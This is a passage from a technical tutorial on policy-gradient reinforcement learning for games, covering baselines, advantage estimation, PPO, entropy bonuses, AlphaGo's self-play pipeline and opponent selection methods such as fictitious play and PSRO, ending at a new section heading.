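Suppose that a policy is winning easily and has a 90% chance of victory whatever it plays. Plain REINFORCE will still make most of its moves there more likely, simply because most of those games end in wins. These updates cancel out in the long run, but until they do they add noise. A baseline removes much of it by comparing the result with what was expected:

∇*J*(θ) = E[Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (*z* − *b*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)) ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>|*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)].

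Here *b*(*s*) is the baseline, usually an estimate of the expected outcome from position *s*. Subtracting it may look as if it would change what the policy learns, but on average it has no effect. The average of the extra term in one position is

*b*(*s*) Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*|*s*) ∇log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*|*s*) = *b*(*s*) Σ<sub>*a*</sub> ∇π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*|*s*) = *b*(*s*) ∇1 = 0.

The first equality is the log-derivative step in reverse. The sum then vanishes because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The argument only works if the baseline doesn't depend on the move the policy chose, since otherwise *b* could not come outside the sum.

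In the winning position, the expected outcome is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Without a baseline, every update has a weight of +1 or −1, so the mean square of the weights is 1. With a baseline of 0.8, a win has a weight of +0.2 and a rare loss has a weight of −1.8, so the mean square falls to 0.36. In general, it falls to 1 − *m*<sup>2</sup>, where *m* is the expected outcome. This kind of baseline therefore helps most when one side is well ahead and has no effect in an even position, where *m* is 0.

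Scoring games as +1 and −1 already centres the rewards when the players are equal, which may be why AlphaGo gained so little from a baseline. Silver and colleagues first trained with a baseline of zero and later used the value network as the baseline, which they say gave "a small performance boost". If a win scored 1 and a loss 0, a policy trained with no baseline would learn nothing from its losses and would strengthen every move in every win. Williams describes a two-choice example in which both rewards are positive. The learner wanders randomly without a baseline and can settle on the worse choice, but a baseline between the two rewards makes every update move towards the better one.

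The expected outcome isn't quite the baseline that minimises the noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) derives the best constant one, which gives more weight to moves whose gradients are large:

*b*\* = E[*R* ‖∇log π‖<sup>2</sup>]/E[‖∇log π‖<sup>2</sup>],

where *R* is the reward and ‖∇log π‖ is the length of the gradient. In the worked position this comes to about +0.02, compared with a mean reward of −0.03. When individual results are +1 or −1, such a difference hardly matters, and the mean is much easier to estimate.

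### Advantages

A baseline corrects for how good the position was, but it still gives every move after that point the same final result to answer for. The advantage measures what a particular move was worth:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

*V*(*s*) is the expected outcome from the position, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected outcome after playing *a* there. The table's fifth column gives the advantages of A, B and C as −0.07, +0.13 and +0.03. If the training program had the exact advantages, it could use them in place of *z* and remove nearly all of the noise from the rest of the game. In practice, it has to estimate them with a value network.

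The usual method comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the change in the predicted outcome between one of the player's turns and the next:

δ<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + γ*V*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − *V*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Here *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is any reward that arrives at that step, which in a board game is zero until the end, and γ is a discount that can reduce the weight of distant rewards. For a game that ends in one result, γ can simply be 1. The estimate of the advantage then adds up the later changes, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ at each step:

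*Â*<sub>*t*</sub> = δ<sub>*t*</sub> + γλδ<sub>*t*+1</sub> + (γλ)<sup>2</sup>δ<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …

At λ = 0, only the immediate change counts. At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving *z* − *V*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>), which is REINFORCE with a baseline. The difference shows in a lost game where the value network predicts +0.1, +0.1, −0.7 and −0.8 at the player's last four turns.

| Move | Predicted outcome before it | Estimate with λ = 0 | With λ = 0.5 | With λ = 1 |
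|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.1 |
| 2 | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The player's chances collapsed after move 2. With λ = 1, move 1 gets as much of the blame as move 2, while with λ = 0, move 2 gets nearly all of it. Even this is only an estimate, because an unusually good reply by the opponent might have caused the collapse, and it takes many games to distinguish that from a bad move.

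Lower values of λ also make training depend more on the value network. If the network wrongly rates a doomed group of stones as safe, training with λ = 0 will reward the moves that led to it, and more games won't fix this unless the network itself improves. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider such bias worse than noise, because more samples can average noise away, while a biased estimate can lead to a poor solution however many samples there are. Intermediate values of λ are a compromise between bias and noise.

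Advantages also help identify which turns are worth training on. In Generals.io, many turns come after the game is effectively decided, so their advantages are close to zero. Straka and colleagues found that training only on the 25% of turns with the largest advantages, positive or negative, halved the time each round of training took. After 24 hours, runs that discarded between a quarter and three quarters of the turns were 150 to 250 Elo points stronger than runs that kept everything. The filtered runs were stronger because they spent less time on uninformative turns and could play more games, not because they learned more from a given number of turns.

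### Limiting the size of an update

The formula for the gradient averages over games played by the current policy. After an update changes the policy, those games are slightly out of date. Strictly speaking, REINFORCE should therefore use each batch once and discard it, which is wasteful when games take a lot of computation to play.

Training repeatedly on the same batch is dangerous, largely because of the lost games. Moves from a lost game have a weight of −1, which makes the objective −log π. This has no upper limit, so repeated updates can keep pushing a move's probability towards zero on the evidence of one loss. The imitation objective is bounded, since log π can't rise above 0.

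PPO, or proximal policy optimization, makes it safer to reuse games. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compare the new policy with the one that played the games through the ratio

ρ<sub>*t*</sub>(θ) = π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>|*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)/π<sub>old</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>|*s*<sub>*t*</sub>),

and maximise

*L*<sup>CLIP</sup>(θ) = E[min(ρ<sub>*t*</sub>*Â*<sub>*t*</sub>, clip(ρ<sub>*t*</sub>, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*Â*<sub>*t*</sub>)].

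The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. ε is often 0.2. Before the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with advantages. As training continues on the same batch, the ratios move away from 1 and some reach the limits. If move B had a probability of 0.3 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding increases once B reaches 0.36. If move A had a probability of 0.6 and a negative advantage, the objective stops rewarding decreases once A falls to 0.48.

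Taking the minimum lets the objective correct changes in the wrong direction. If updates for other positions push B down to 0.2, the clipped term would be constant, so its gradient would be zero and wouldn't correct the change. The unclipped term is smaller, so the minimum selects it, and its gradient pushes B back up. Clipping removes the gradient that would push a probability further past the limit, but updates for other positions can still move it past the limit because they change the same network parameters.

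Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. With several passes over each batch and no clipping, the average score was −0.39, mainly because one task scored far worse than random. Clipping raised the average to 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2, and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30 games, but ACER, a more complicated method, had the best score at the end of training in 28, compared with 19 for PPO. This suggests that PPO's main strength on Atari was learning quickly. None of these tasks involved an opponent that was also learning.

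### Keeping alternatives alive

A policy gradient can make a policy too certain too early. After some lucky wins with one move, the policy plays that move more often and tests the alternatives less. An entropy bonus pushes against this. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

*H*(π) = −Σ<sub>*a*</sub> π(*a*|*s*) log π(*a*|*s*).

It is zero when one move has all the probability and highest when every move is equally likely. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds β∇*H* to the policy gradient, where β sets the strength of the bonus, and reports that this discourages policies from settling too soon on a single inferior choice. In PPO, the complete objective is

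E[*L*<sup>CLIP</sup> − *c*<sub>1</sub>(*V*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) − *V*<sup>target</sup>)<sup>2</sup> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*H*(π)],

where the middle term trains the value network and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> set the balance between the three.

The bonus has the same effect as an extra reward of −β log π(*a*) for each move, which is larger for rarer moves. In the worked position, β = 0.01 would change the logits of A, B and C by a further −0.0023, +0.0009 and +0.0014. The changes to A and B are small compared with those from the policy gradient, but the bonus increases the upward push on C by about half.

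With an entropy bonus, the policy is no longer trained only to win. If the bonus stays constant, the ideal policy keeps some probability on worse moves. Mei and colleagues proved that entropy makes learning much faster in a simplified setting, but learning then approaches the best policy for the combined objective, which is not the one that wins most. A common remedy is to reduce the bonus during training, as Straka and colleagues did.

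### Why the opponent should be about as strong

The result of a game is most informative when the players are evenly matched. Against an equal opponent, a move that makes a player 20 Elo points stronger for the rest of the game raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 52.9%. By the same two-standard-error test as before, detecting that difference would take roughly 2,400 games with the move and as many without it. Against a much weaker opponent, the same move might raise the chance of winning only from 99% to about 99.1%, and detecting the difference would take about 65,000 games with the move and as many without it. A far stronger opponent causes the same problem, because the player loses nearly every game.

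Self-play solves this automatically, since an opponent with the same parameters is equally strong at every stage. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, built a similar balance into tasks that have no natural opponent. One copy of the program, Alice, sets a task by carrying out some actions, and another copy, Bob, has to undo or repeat them. Alice's reward increases with the time Bob takes and decreases with the time she takes, so her best choice is the simplest task that Bob can't yet do. In a small test where Bob had to walk along a hallway, an Alice that moved at random helped him at first but later held him back, because her random steps never went far enough for him to practise long walks.

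Matching players evenly doesn't help if neither can win. In Generals.io, two untrained players rarely find each other's bases, so almost no game produces a useful result. Straka and colleagues therefore had to start with the bases close together.

### What the policy gradient cannot do

The expected change in a move's logit contains the move's probability as a factor. A policy that gives a brilliant move a probability of one in a million will try it about once in a million visits to the position, and until then no result can show that the move is good. If the move's probability is exactly zero, it stays at zero.

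Training can also favor a worse move over the best one if the best one starts out rare. Mei and colleagues give an example with three moves worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the expected change in the second move's logit is more than four times that of the best move, so the policy learns to play the second move first. Once it plays that move nearly all the time, its average reward is close to 0.9, the best move's advantage is only 0.1, and further progress is slow. If the first two starting probabilities are swapped, the policy learns the best move directly. A supervised policy that gives the right move a probability of a few percent is therefore a much better starting point than one that gives it almost none.

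Williams expected REINFORCE to reach only a local optimum in general, a policy that no small change can improve even though a very different one would be better. He also pointed out that some versions can settle on the worse of two choices even though every expected update favours the better one. A run of bad luck can lead such a learner to always pick the worse choice before it has tried the better one enough.

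Later proofs are more encouraging, but only for much simpler problems. Mei and colleagues showed that with exact gradients and a separate logit for every move in every position, the policy approaches the best one, and its shortfall after *t* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. *Small steps no more* removes the need for exact gradients when there is only one decision to make and no two choices are equally good. With softmax probabilities and any constant step size, the learner ends up at the best choice with probability 1. The factor 1 − π in the update protects the learner by shrinking the updates as it becomes more certain, so it never stops trying alternatives altogether. More aggressive updates can lose this protection.

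These guarantees assume unlimited training time. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends them to choices that share parameters in a simple way, and notes that convergence can take exponentially long in the worst case. Go networks share parameters in far more complicated ways. In self-play the opponent also changes, so a policy may cycle between strategies instead of improving.

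Local optima arise in games because a good move may depend on a good follow-up. For example, a sacrifice might win 90% of games if the policy finds the right continuation and 20% if it doesn't, while a safe move wins 50%. A policy that finds the continuation one time in ten wins only 27% of games after the sacrifice, so training makes the sacrifice less likely. The policy would have to find the continuation more than about 43% of the time for the sacrifice to win more often than the safe move. It can still learn the continuation from games in which it sacrifices, but those games become rarer as training proceeds. Starting from expert games may help, since players who make such sacrifices usually know how to follow them up.

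## The AlphaGo procedure, step by step

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy first on human games and then by self-play, so reinforcement learning started from a policy that already played sensible moves. Silver and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in January 2016. The self-play stage adds very little to REINFORCE, so it is one of the simpler procedures to reproduce.

### Training the policy

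1. Copy the supervised policy's parameters into a second network of the same design. This is the current policy. Put another copy of the same parameters in the opponent pool.

2. Draw an opponent at random from the pool and play 128 games in parallel between it and the current policy. The current policy samples its moves from its probabilities, as the policy-gradient formula requires.

3. Play every game to the end and score it +1 if the current policy won or −1 if it lost. Under AlphaGo's rules, White receives 7.5 points for moving second, and the half point rules out draws.

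4. Replay the games. Feed each position back into the network, compute the gradient for the move played there, and weight it by the result minus the baseline. Add up these terms, divide by 128, and change the parameters by that amount times a step size.

5. Repeat from step 2. After every 500 iterations, add a copy of the current parameters to the pool.

DeepMind ran 10,000 iterations, totaling 1.28 million games, eight times as many as in the human collection. The opponent pool started with only the supervised policy, gained its second member after 64,000 games, and had about 20 by the end. Silver and colleagues used earlier versions of the policy as opponents to stop it from overfitting to its own current play.

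The whole pipeline ran twice. The first pass used a baseline of zero and produced the value network that served as the baseline for the second. Silver and colleagues don't say whether the second pass started again from the supervised parameters, or which pass produced the published win rates.

The published formula sums over all the moves in a game, including the opponent's, but according to the derivation of the policy gradient, only the current policy's moves belong in the sum. Silver and colleagues also give no step size for self-play, so anyone repeating the work has to find one by experiment. For supervised training, they started at 0.003 and halved it every 80 million steps.

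| Stage | Data | Updates | Time on 50 graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy | 28.4 million positions from human games | 340 million batches of 16 positions | about 3 weeks |
| Self-play policy | 1.28 million games | 10,000 batches of 128 games | 1 day |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a separate game | 50 million batches of 32 positions | 1 week |

One day is surprisingly short for this many games. *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, a presentation from after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, lists a week instead, though it may describe a later version of the program. A day is at least possible. It allows 8.6 seconds for each iteration, and 128 games of 300 moves require 38,400 network evaluations. At 4.8 milliseconds each, these would take about 184 seconds on one processor, or less than 4 seconds split across 50 processors. Updating the network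 takes up some of the remaining time.

The self-play stage therefore used about a twentieth as much computation as the supervised stage. It only had to improve a policy that had already been trained for three weeks, so the comparison doesn't show that self-play generally needs less computation than imitation.

A win rate measured over 128 games has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so each of the 10,000 updates was very noisy, but training worked. In a 2016 presentation, *AlphaGo for RLers*, a researcher using the name mooopan concluded that REINFORCE scales surprisingly well and that high variance is tolerable with enough computing power.

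### How much stronger the policy became

After one day of training without any new human games, the self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the supervised policy, which corresponds to a lead of at least 240 Elo points. Neither policy used search.

However, the self-play policy also trained against the supervised policy, so it could have learned to exploit that policy's particular weaknesses. The supervised policy was the only opponent for the first 500 iterations, and it played in about 18% of all training games if every draw from the pool was uniform.

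Some of the gain may also have come from reinforcement learning concentrating the probability on fewer moves, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. Klein writes that the self-play policy always chose its most probable move, but Silver and colleagues report that they sampled its moves in these tests. They don't say how the supervised policy chose its moves. A match against the supervised policy sampled at a low temperature would have shown how much self-play added beyond this effect.

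Pachi, an open-source Monte Carlo program ranked 2 amateur dan on the KGS server, is a better test because it was not used in training. The self-play policy won 85% of its games against Pachi without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues compared this with the 11% that Maddison and colleagues had achieved with a purely supervised network.

That comparison overstates the gain from self-play, because AlphaGo's own supervised policy, tested in a separate tournament, already did much better against Pachi than the earlier network.

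| Policy, playing without search | Pachi's simulations per move | Win rate against Pachi |
|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues' supervised network | 100,000 | 11% |
| AlphaGo's supervised policy | 400,000 | 55% |
| AlphaGo's self-play policy | 100,000 | 85% |

In Elo terms, the earlier network's 11% win rate puts it 363 points behind Pachi, the supervised policy's 55% puts it 35 points ahead, and the self-play policy's 85% puts it 301 points ahead. The self-play policy is therefore about 660 points stronger than the earlier network, but only about 270 points stronger than the supervised policy. The true gap between AlphaGo's two policies is probably a little smaller, since the supervised policy faced a Pachi that searched four times as much. This agrees well with the lead of at least 240 points in the direct match, and it suggests that the self-play policy had become stronger in general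 instead of just learning to beat its predecessor.

The rest of the improvement came before self-play began. The two supervised networks were about equally accurate, but AlphaGo's received more information about captures, including how many of its own stones a move would put at risk, which may explain part of the difference. Comparing the self-play policy with an older supervised network would therefore overstate the gain from self-play. The right baseline is the exact policy from which self-play started.

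Silver and colleagues published no learning curve for the self-play stage, so readers can't tell whether the policy was still improving when training ended after 10,000 iterations. They also did not report the number of games or margin of error for the 80% and 85% results.

The policy's overall strength is also uncertain. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* put it at about 3 amateur dan. This fits the Pachi result, because Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with roughly 230 Elo points. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) rates AlphaGo without search at about 2,200. But Silver and colleagues rated only one version without search, the supervised policy, and it scored 1,517. Adding the 240 points from the direct match gives about 1,760 for the self-play policy.

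The difference matters for judging Liu and Wang's claim that their own program, QZero, is comparable to AlphaGo. QZero started from random play and learned without human games or search, by predicting the value of each move instead of following a policy gradient. After five months on seven graphics processors, it reached 5 dan on an online server, which Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. If the two rating scales match, QZero was clearly stronger than AlphaGo's self-play policy, but they may not, since one depends on ranks on a particular server and the other on a professional player's rating.

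Plain REINFORCE may also have limited the policy's strength. It scores a move by its average result over the replies the opponent happens to play. Suppose a move wins against every reply except one, and the opponent finds that reply 10% of the time. The move's average reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so training makes it more likely, even though a good opponent would refute it every time. In ordinary self-play, the opponent may eventually learn the refutation, and training would then stop rewarding the move. *Adversarial Policy Gradient for Alternating Markov Games* proposes estimating the minimum result over the opponent's replies instead of the mean. In experiments on Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, policies trained this way played better without search than those trained with versions of REINFORCE.

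### Generating data for the value network

DeepMind also used self-play to train AlphaGo's value network, where the shortage of expert data was much clearer than it had been for the policy. Silver and colleagues first trained the network on complete KGS games. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual outcomes, was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on the test games, so the network had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.

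The KGS collection contains only 160,000 results, and positions from the same game share a result and are far from independent. Stones in Go stay in place unless captured, so successive positions usually differ by a single stone. The network can learn to recognise a game by a distinctive arrangement of stones and memorise its winner, which lowers the error on all the later positions from that game.

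The policy suffered less from this problem because every position had its own label, the move the player chose. Choosing one position from each human game would have removed the correlation but left only 160,000 training examples.

DeepMind used self-play to generate 30 million games, enough to keep only one position from each and still have a large data set. As Klein points out, taking every position from about 150,000 games would have produced as many positions with much less computation, but it would have brought back the memorisation.

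Each game had three phases:

1. The program picked a number *U* at random between 1 and 450, and the supervised policy played the first *U* − 1 moves for both sides.
2. The program played move *U* at random, with every legal move equally likely.
3. The self-play policy played both sides until the end of the game.

If *U* is 120, for example, the supervised policy plays the first 119 moves and the 120th is random. Only the position after the 120th move goes into the data set, together with the final result from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

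Silver and colleagues used the supervised policy and the random move to make the positions more varied. The random move probably also helped because a search has to evaluate the consequences of many bad moves, and strong players' games contain few positions that follow an obvious blunder.

The position has to come after the random move because the value network is meant to predict how the game would end if the self-play policy played both sides. The self-play policy makes every move from that position onwards, so the result is an unbiased sample of what the network should predict. The result would be misleading for a position at move 50 of the same game, since it would also depend on 69 more moves by the supervised policy and on the random move. Later positions would also have suitable results, but they would be correlated with the one already chosen.

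On the new data, the value network's error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing. The gap had fallen from 0.18 to 0.008, even though training used each position about 53 times. Memorising results apparently had little benefit when there were 30 million separate ones.

The fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret because the two figures come from different test sets. A random move can leave one side so far behind that the winner is easy to predict. Human results may also be harder to predict because players differ in skill, and more than a third of the KGS games gave the weaker player a handicap.

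Silver and colleagues also tested the network on positions from human games and found that what it had learned from self-play carried over. It was consistently more accurate than playouts with AlphaGo's fast policy, which chooses moves quickly from simple patterns. A single evaluation by the network came close to the accuracy of 100 playouts with the self-play policy and took 15,000 times less computation.

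Many games of Go end well before move 450, and Silver and colleagues don't say what the program did when a game finished before move *U*. They also don't report how long the 30 million games took to generate. At the speed of the policy's self-play stage, 50 graphics processors would have needed about 23 days, although that stage also spent time updating the policy, which generating these games didn't require. Improving the policy took little computing, but it was only part of the computing that self-play required in AlphaGo.

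Many later policy-gradient systems train the policy and value networks together. mooopan noted that Silver and colleagues don't explain why they trained AlphaGo's separately, and guessed that outcomes may have been harder to learn than moves. The value network's memorisation of human games fits this guess, but DeepMind published no experiment that tested it.

### The weaker policy guided the search better

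In its matches, AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, with one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. Silver and colleagues used the supervised policy to suggest moves in the final program because AlphaGo played better with it than with the self-play policy. This was true even though the self-play policy won four in five games against the supervised one.

The search needs something different from a policy than a player without search does. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest sum *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average value that the search has found for the move so far, and *u* is a bonus that encourages it to try moves it has rarely visited:

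*u*(*s*, *a*) = *c* *P*(*s*, *a*) √*N*(*s*)/(1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability the policy gives move *a* in position *s*, *N*(*s*) is the number of simulations that have passed through *s*, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number that continued with *a*, and *c* is a constant, which AlphaGo set to 5. A move with a low probability gets a small bonus, so the search may take a long time to examine it.

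Suppose the best move is unusual and the search hasn't tried it after 100 simulations. If the policy gives it a probability of 5%, its bonus is 5 × 0.05 × 10 = 2.5. Values of *Q* lie between −1 and +1, so the search will soon try the move. If the policy gives it only 0.1%, the bonus is 0.05, and the search will keep choosing well-explored alternatives that look even slightly promising. After 10,000 simulations without trying it, the bonus would still be only 0.5.

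Silver and colleagues suggest that the supervised policy worked better in the search "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best move. A policy trained on many players' choices spreads its probability over the moves that different players would consider, and the search can examine these and reject the bad ones. Without search, the same spread weakens the policy because it sometimes plays one of the bad moves.

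This explanation is plausible but only a conjecture. Silver and colleagues don't report how varied either policy's moves were, or how much strength AlphaGo lost with the self-play policy. The search settings may also have suited the supervised policy better, if DeepMind tuned them with that policy in place.

Raising the self-play policy's temperature would spread its probabilities more evenly, which would be a fairly direct test of whether lack of variety was the main problem. If it was, AlphaGo should recover much of the lost strength. The published results don't include this experiment. AlphaGo did apply a temperature of 0.67 to the supervised policy, which made its probabilities more concentrated. If DeepMind chose that value because it worked best, more variety was not always better, even for the search.

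AlphaGo played better with a value network trained on results from the self-play policy than with one trained on results from the weaker supervised policy. The value network should tell the search who wins under good play, and a stronger policy's results are usually closer to that. If a group of stones can survive only with accurate defence, a weak policy will often lose it and make the position look worse than it is.

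In its matches, AlphaGo used two policies trained on human games, one to suggest moves and a faster one to play positions out. The self-play policy contributed through the value network but never suggested or chose a move. For a program with search, expert data were still the better source of candidate moves, even though self-play had produced the better player.

Silver and colleagues rated several versions of the program on a single machine:

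| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Supervised policy alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Search with the supervised policy and value network | 2,177 |
| Search with the supervised policy and fast playouts | 2,416 |
| Search with all three | 2,890 |

A larger version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none.

Removing the value network from the complete program lowered its rating by 474 points. That drop is the best available estimate of what self-play data added, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the policy-gradient stage, because DeepMind could have skipped that stage and trained a value network on 30 million games generated by the supervised policy. Silver and colleagues tried such a network and found it worse, but they didn't publish its rating, so the policy gradient's share of the 474 points is unknown.

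## Choosing opponents and keeping training stable

A policy that trains only against its current self can get better at beating that one opponent without getting better at the game. This is why AlphaGo's policy also played its earlier versions. The risk is greater in games with hidden information, where a predictable player loses and every strategy has a counter, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Circling in rock-paper-scissors

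Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The safest policy is to choose each move at random with probability 1/3. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing policy alone, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. An opponent who knows any other policy can beat it on average by always playing one well-chosen move.

Suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and trains against a copy of itself. Paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 on average, scissors earns −0.25, and rock earns 0. The policy's average is zero because both sides play the same way. With a step size of 2, paper's logit rises by 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125 on average, and scissors' logit falls by the same amount. As paper becomes more common, scissors becomes the better choice, and as scissors becomes more common, rock does.

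The last column of the table gives the policy's exploitability, which here is the average reward of the opponent best suited to beating it.

| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 34.6% | 46.8% | 18.6% | 0.16 |
| 8 | 16.7% | 55.1% | 28.2% | 0.38 |
| 12 | 14.8% | 22.9% | 62.3% | 0.39 |
| 16 | 29.7% | 11.9% | 58.4% | 0.46 |
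| 20 | 71.7% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 0.54 |

After 20 steps the policy favours rock again, more heavily than at the start. Every version beats the one just before it, but the version at step 12 loses to the original by about 0.1 points a game.

The policy drifts outwards because each step is straight while the path curves. Near the equilibrium, one full circle multiplies the policy's distance from it by about 3.3 with a step size of 2, 1.8 with a step size of 1, and 1.06 with a step size of 0.1. Smaller steps slow the drift, but even infinitely small steps would only return the policy to its starting point.

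Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) that plain policy-gradient self-play generally cycles, diverges or behaves chaotically in imperfect-information games.

An entropy bonus can stop this. The next table repeats the calculation with a bonus of strength β = 0.2.

| Step | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
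| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 31.9% | 44.3% | 23.9% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 24.9% | 37.2% | 37.9% | 0.12 |
| 12 | 33.4% | 27.0% | 39.7% | 0.13 |
| 16 | 39.7% | 30.8% | 29.5% | 0.10 |
| 20 | 32.0% | 38.2% | 29.8% | 0.06 |

The policy still circles the equilibrium, but it spirals inwards. Near the equilibrium, a step of size *s* multiplies the squared distance by (1 − *s*β/3)<sup>2</sup> + *s*<sup>2</sup>/27. The policy approaches the equilibrium only if this factor is below 1, which requires β above about 0.12 with a step size of 2 and about 0.06 with a step size of 1. A bonus that is too weak for the step size slows the outward drift without reversing it.

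Rock-paper-scissors makes the entropy bonus look better than it is, because the game's equilibrium is the policy with the highest entropy. In most games, the bonus also pulls the policy away from the equilibrium.

### Signs of trouble in a real run

Saving versions of the policy at regular intervals and playing them all against each other is a good way to detect cycles. If new versions beat recent ones but lose to much older ones, training is cycling. The average reward in self-play doesn't reveal this, because it stays near zero whether the policy is improving or cycling.

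The full table of results matters because a single rating can hide a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, all three get the same Elo rating. In games with hidden information, the saved versions should also sample their moves as they did in training. Always playing the most probable move would make them predictable and create weaknesses that the trained policy doesn't have.

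A sudden fall in entropy is another warning sign. Some decline is normal as a policy learns which moves are bad, but in the first table above, entropy fell from 1.04 to 0.78 (the maximum is 1.10) while the policy got worse. A fall is most worrying in positions where several moves are reasonable.

The policy may also come to rely on one narrow plan, such as the same early attack in nearly every game. To test whether the plan is good, researchers can freeze the policy and train a new opponent only to beat it. If that opponent soon wins most games, the plan worked only because the policy's usual opponents had forgotten how to counter it or had never learned.

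### Playing earlier versions

Training against only the current self needs the fewest resources, because both sides of every game can supply training data and there are no old networks to store. Hidden information doesn't rule this choice out, since Straka and colleagues used plain policy-gradient self-play to reach superhuman play in Generals.io, a hidden-information game.

Training against a pool of its past versions penalises a policy for forgetting how to beat them. If the pool still contains versions that favour rock, a policy that drifts towards scissors loses to them. But the policy beats most old versions easily, so those games provide little information. The pool also contains only strategies that the policy has already tried, so it can't prepare the policy for a new one.

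Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained OpenAI Five with PPO for ten months to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map that each side sees only in part. OpenAI Five mixed the two kinds of opponent, playing 80% of its games against the latest version of itself and 20% against past versions. Each past version had a score that fell when the current policy beat it, and versions with higher scores were chosen more often. As a result, few of those games were against opponents that had become too easy.

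In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against public teams, under rules that allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. These results show that a simple mixture can work at a very large scale, but measuring how much the past opponents contributed would take a second run of similar size without them.

### Fictitious play and PSRO

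Fictitious play goes further and trains each new policy to beat the average of all earlier ones:

π<sub>*t*</sub> = best response to avg(π<sub>1</sub>, …, π<sub>*t*−1</sub>).

Playing the average means picking one earlier policy at random before the game and using it throughout. In rock-paper-scissors, the best responses keep cycling through the three moves, repeating each for longer and longer, while their average approaches playing each move a third of the time. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of the average goes to zero.

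The drawback is that finding each best response is a complete reinforcement-learning problem, and the method may need a great many of them. Rudolph and colleagues ran it with exact best responses on small board games with hidden moves. After 512 rounds, exploitability was still 0.10, 0.19 and 0.29 in three of the four games. A version of counterfactual regret minimisation, which adjusts each decision by how much better the alternatives would have done, brought exploitability below 0.002 in all three. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) saves some of this work by training one network to find the best response and a second to approximate the average strategy by imitating the first network's past choices.

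Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, choose the mixture of opponents more carefully. The method builds on an older algorithm called double oracle and repeats a short loop:

1. Play every policy in the population against every other, and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game in which each player picks one policy, and find its Nash equilibrium, σ.
3. Train a new policy to beat opponents drawn from σ, and add it to the population.

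If PSRO starts with a policy that always plays rock, it first adds paper. Paper beats rock, so σ puts all its weight on paper, and PSRO adds scissors next. The equilibrium of the three policies puts one third of the weight on each, and nothing can beat it, so PSRO has solved the game with three policies.

Larger games may need far more rounds. Rudolph and colleagues cite a proof that double oracle can take exponentially many. Filling in the table of results also takes many games. At 1,000 games per pair, a population of 20 needs 190,000, and none of them necessarily provides training data. The result is a mixture of networks, so a developer who wants a single policy needs another step. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, used a related but more elaborate league of opponents.

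### Penalties that move the equilibrium within reach

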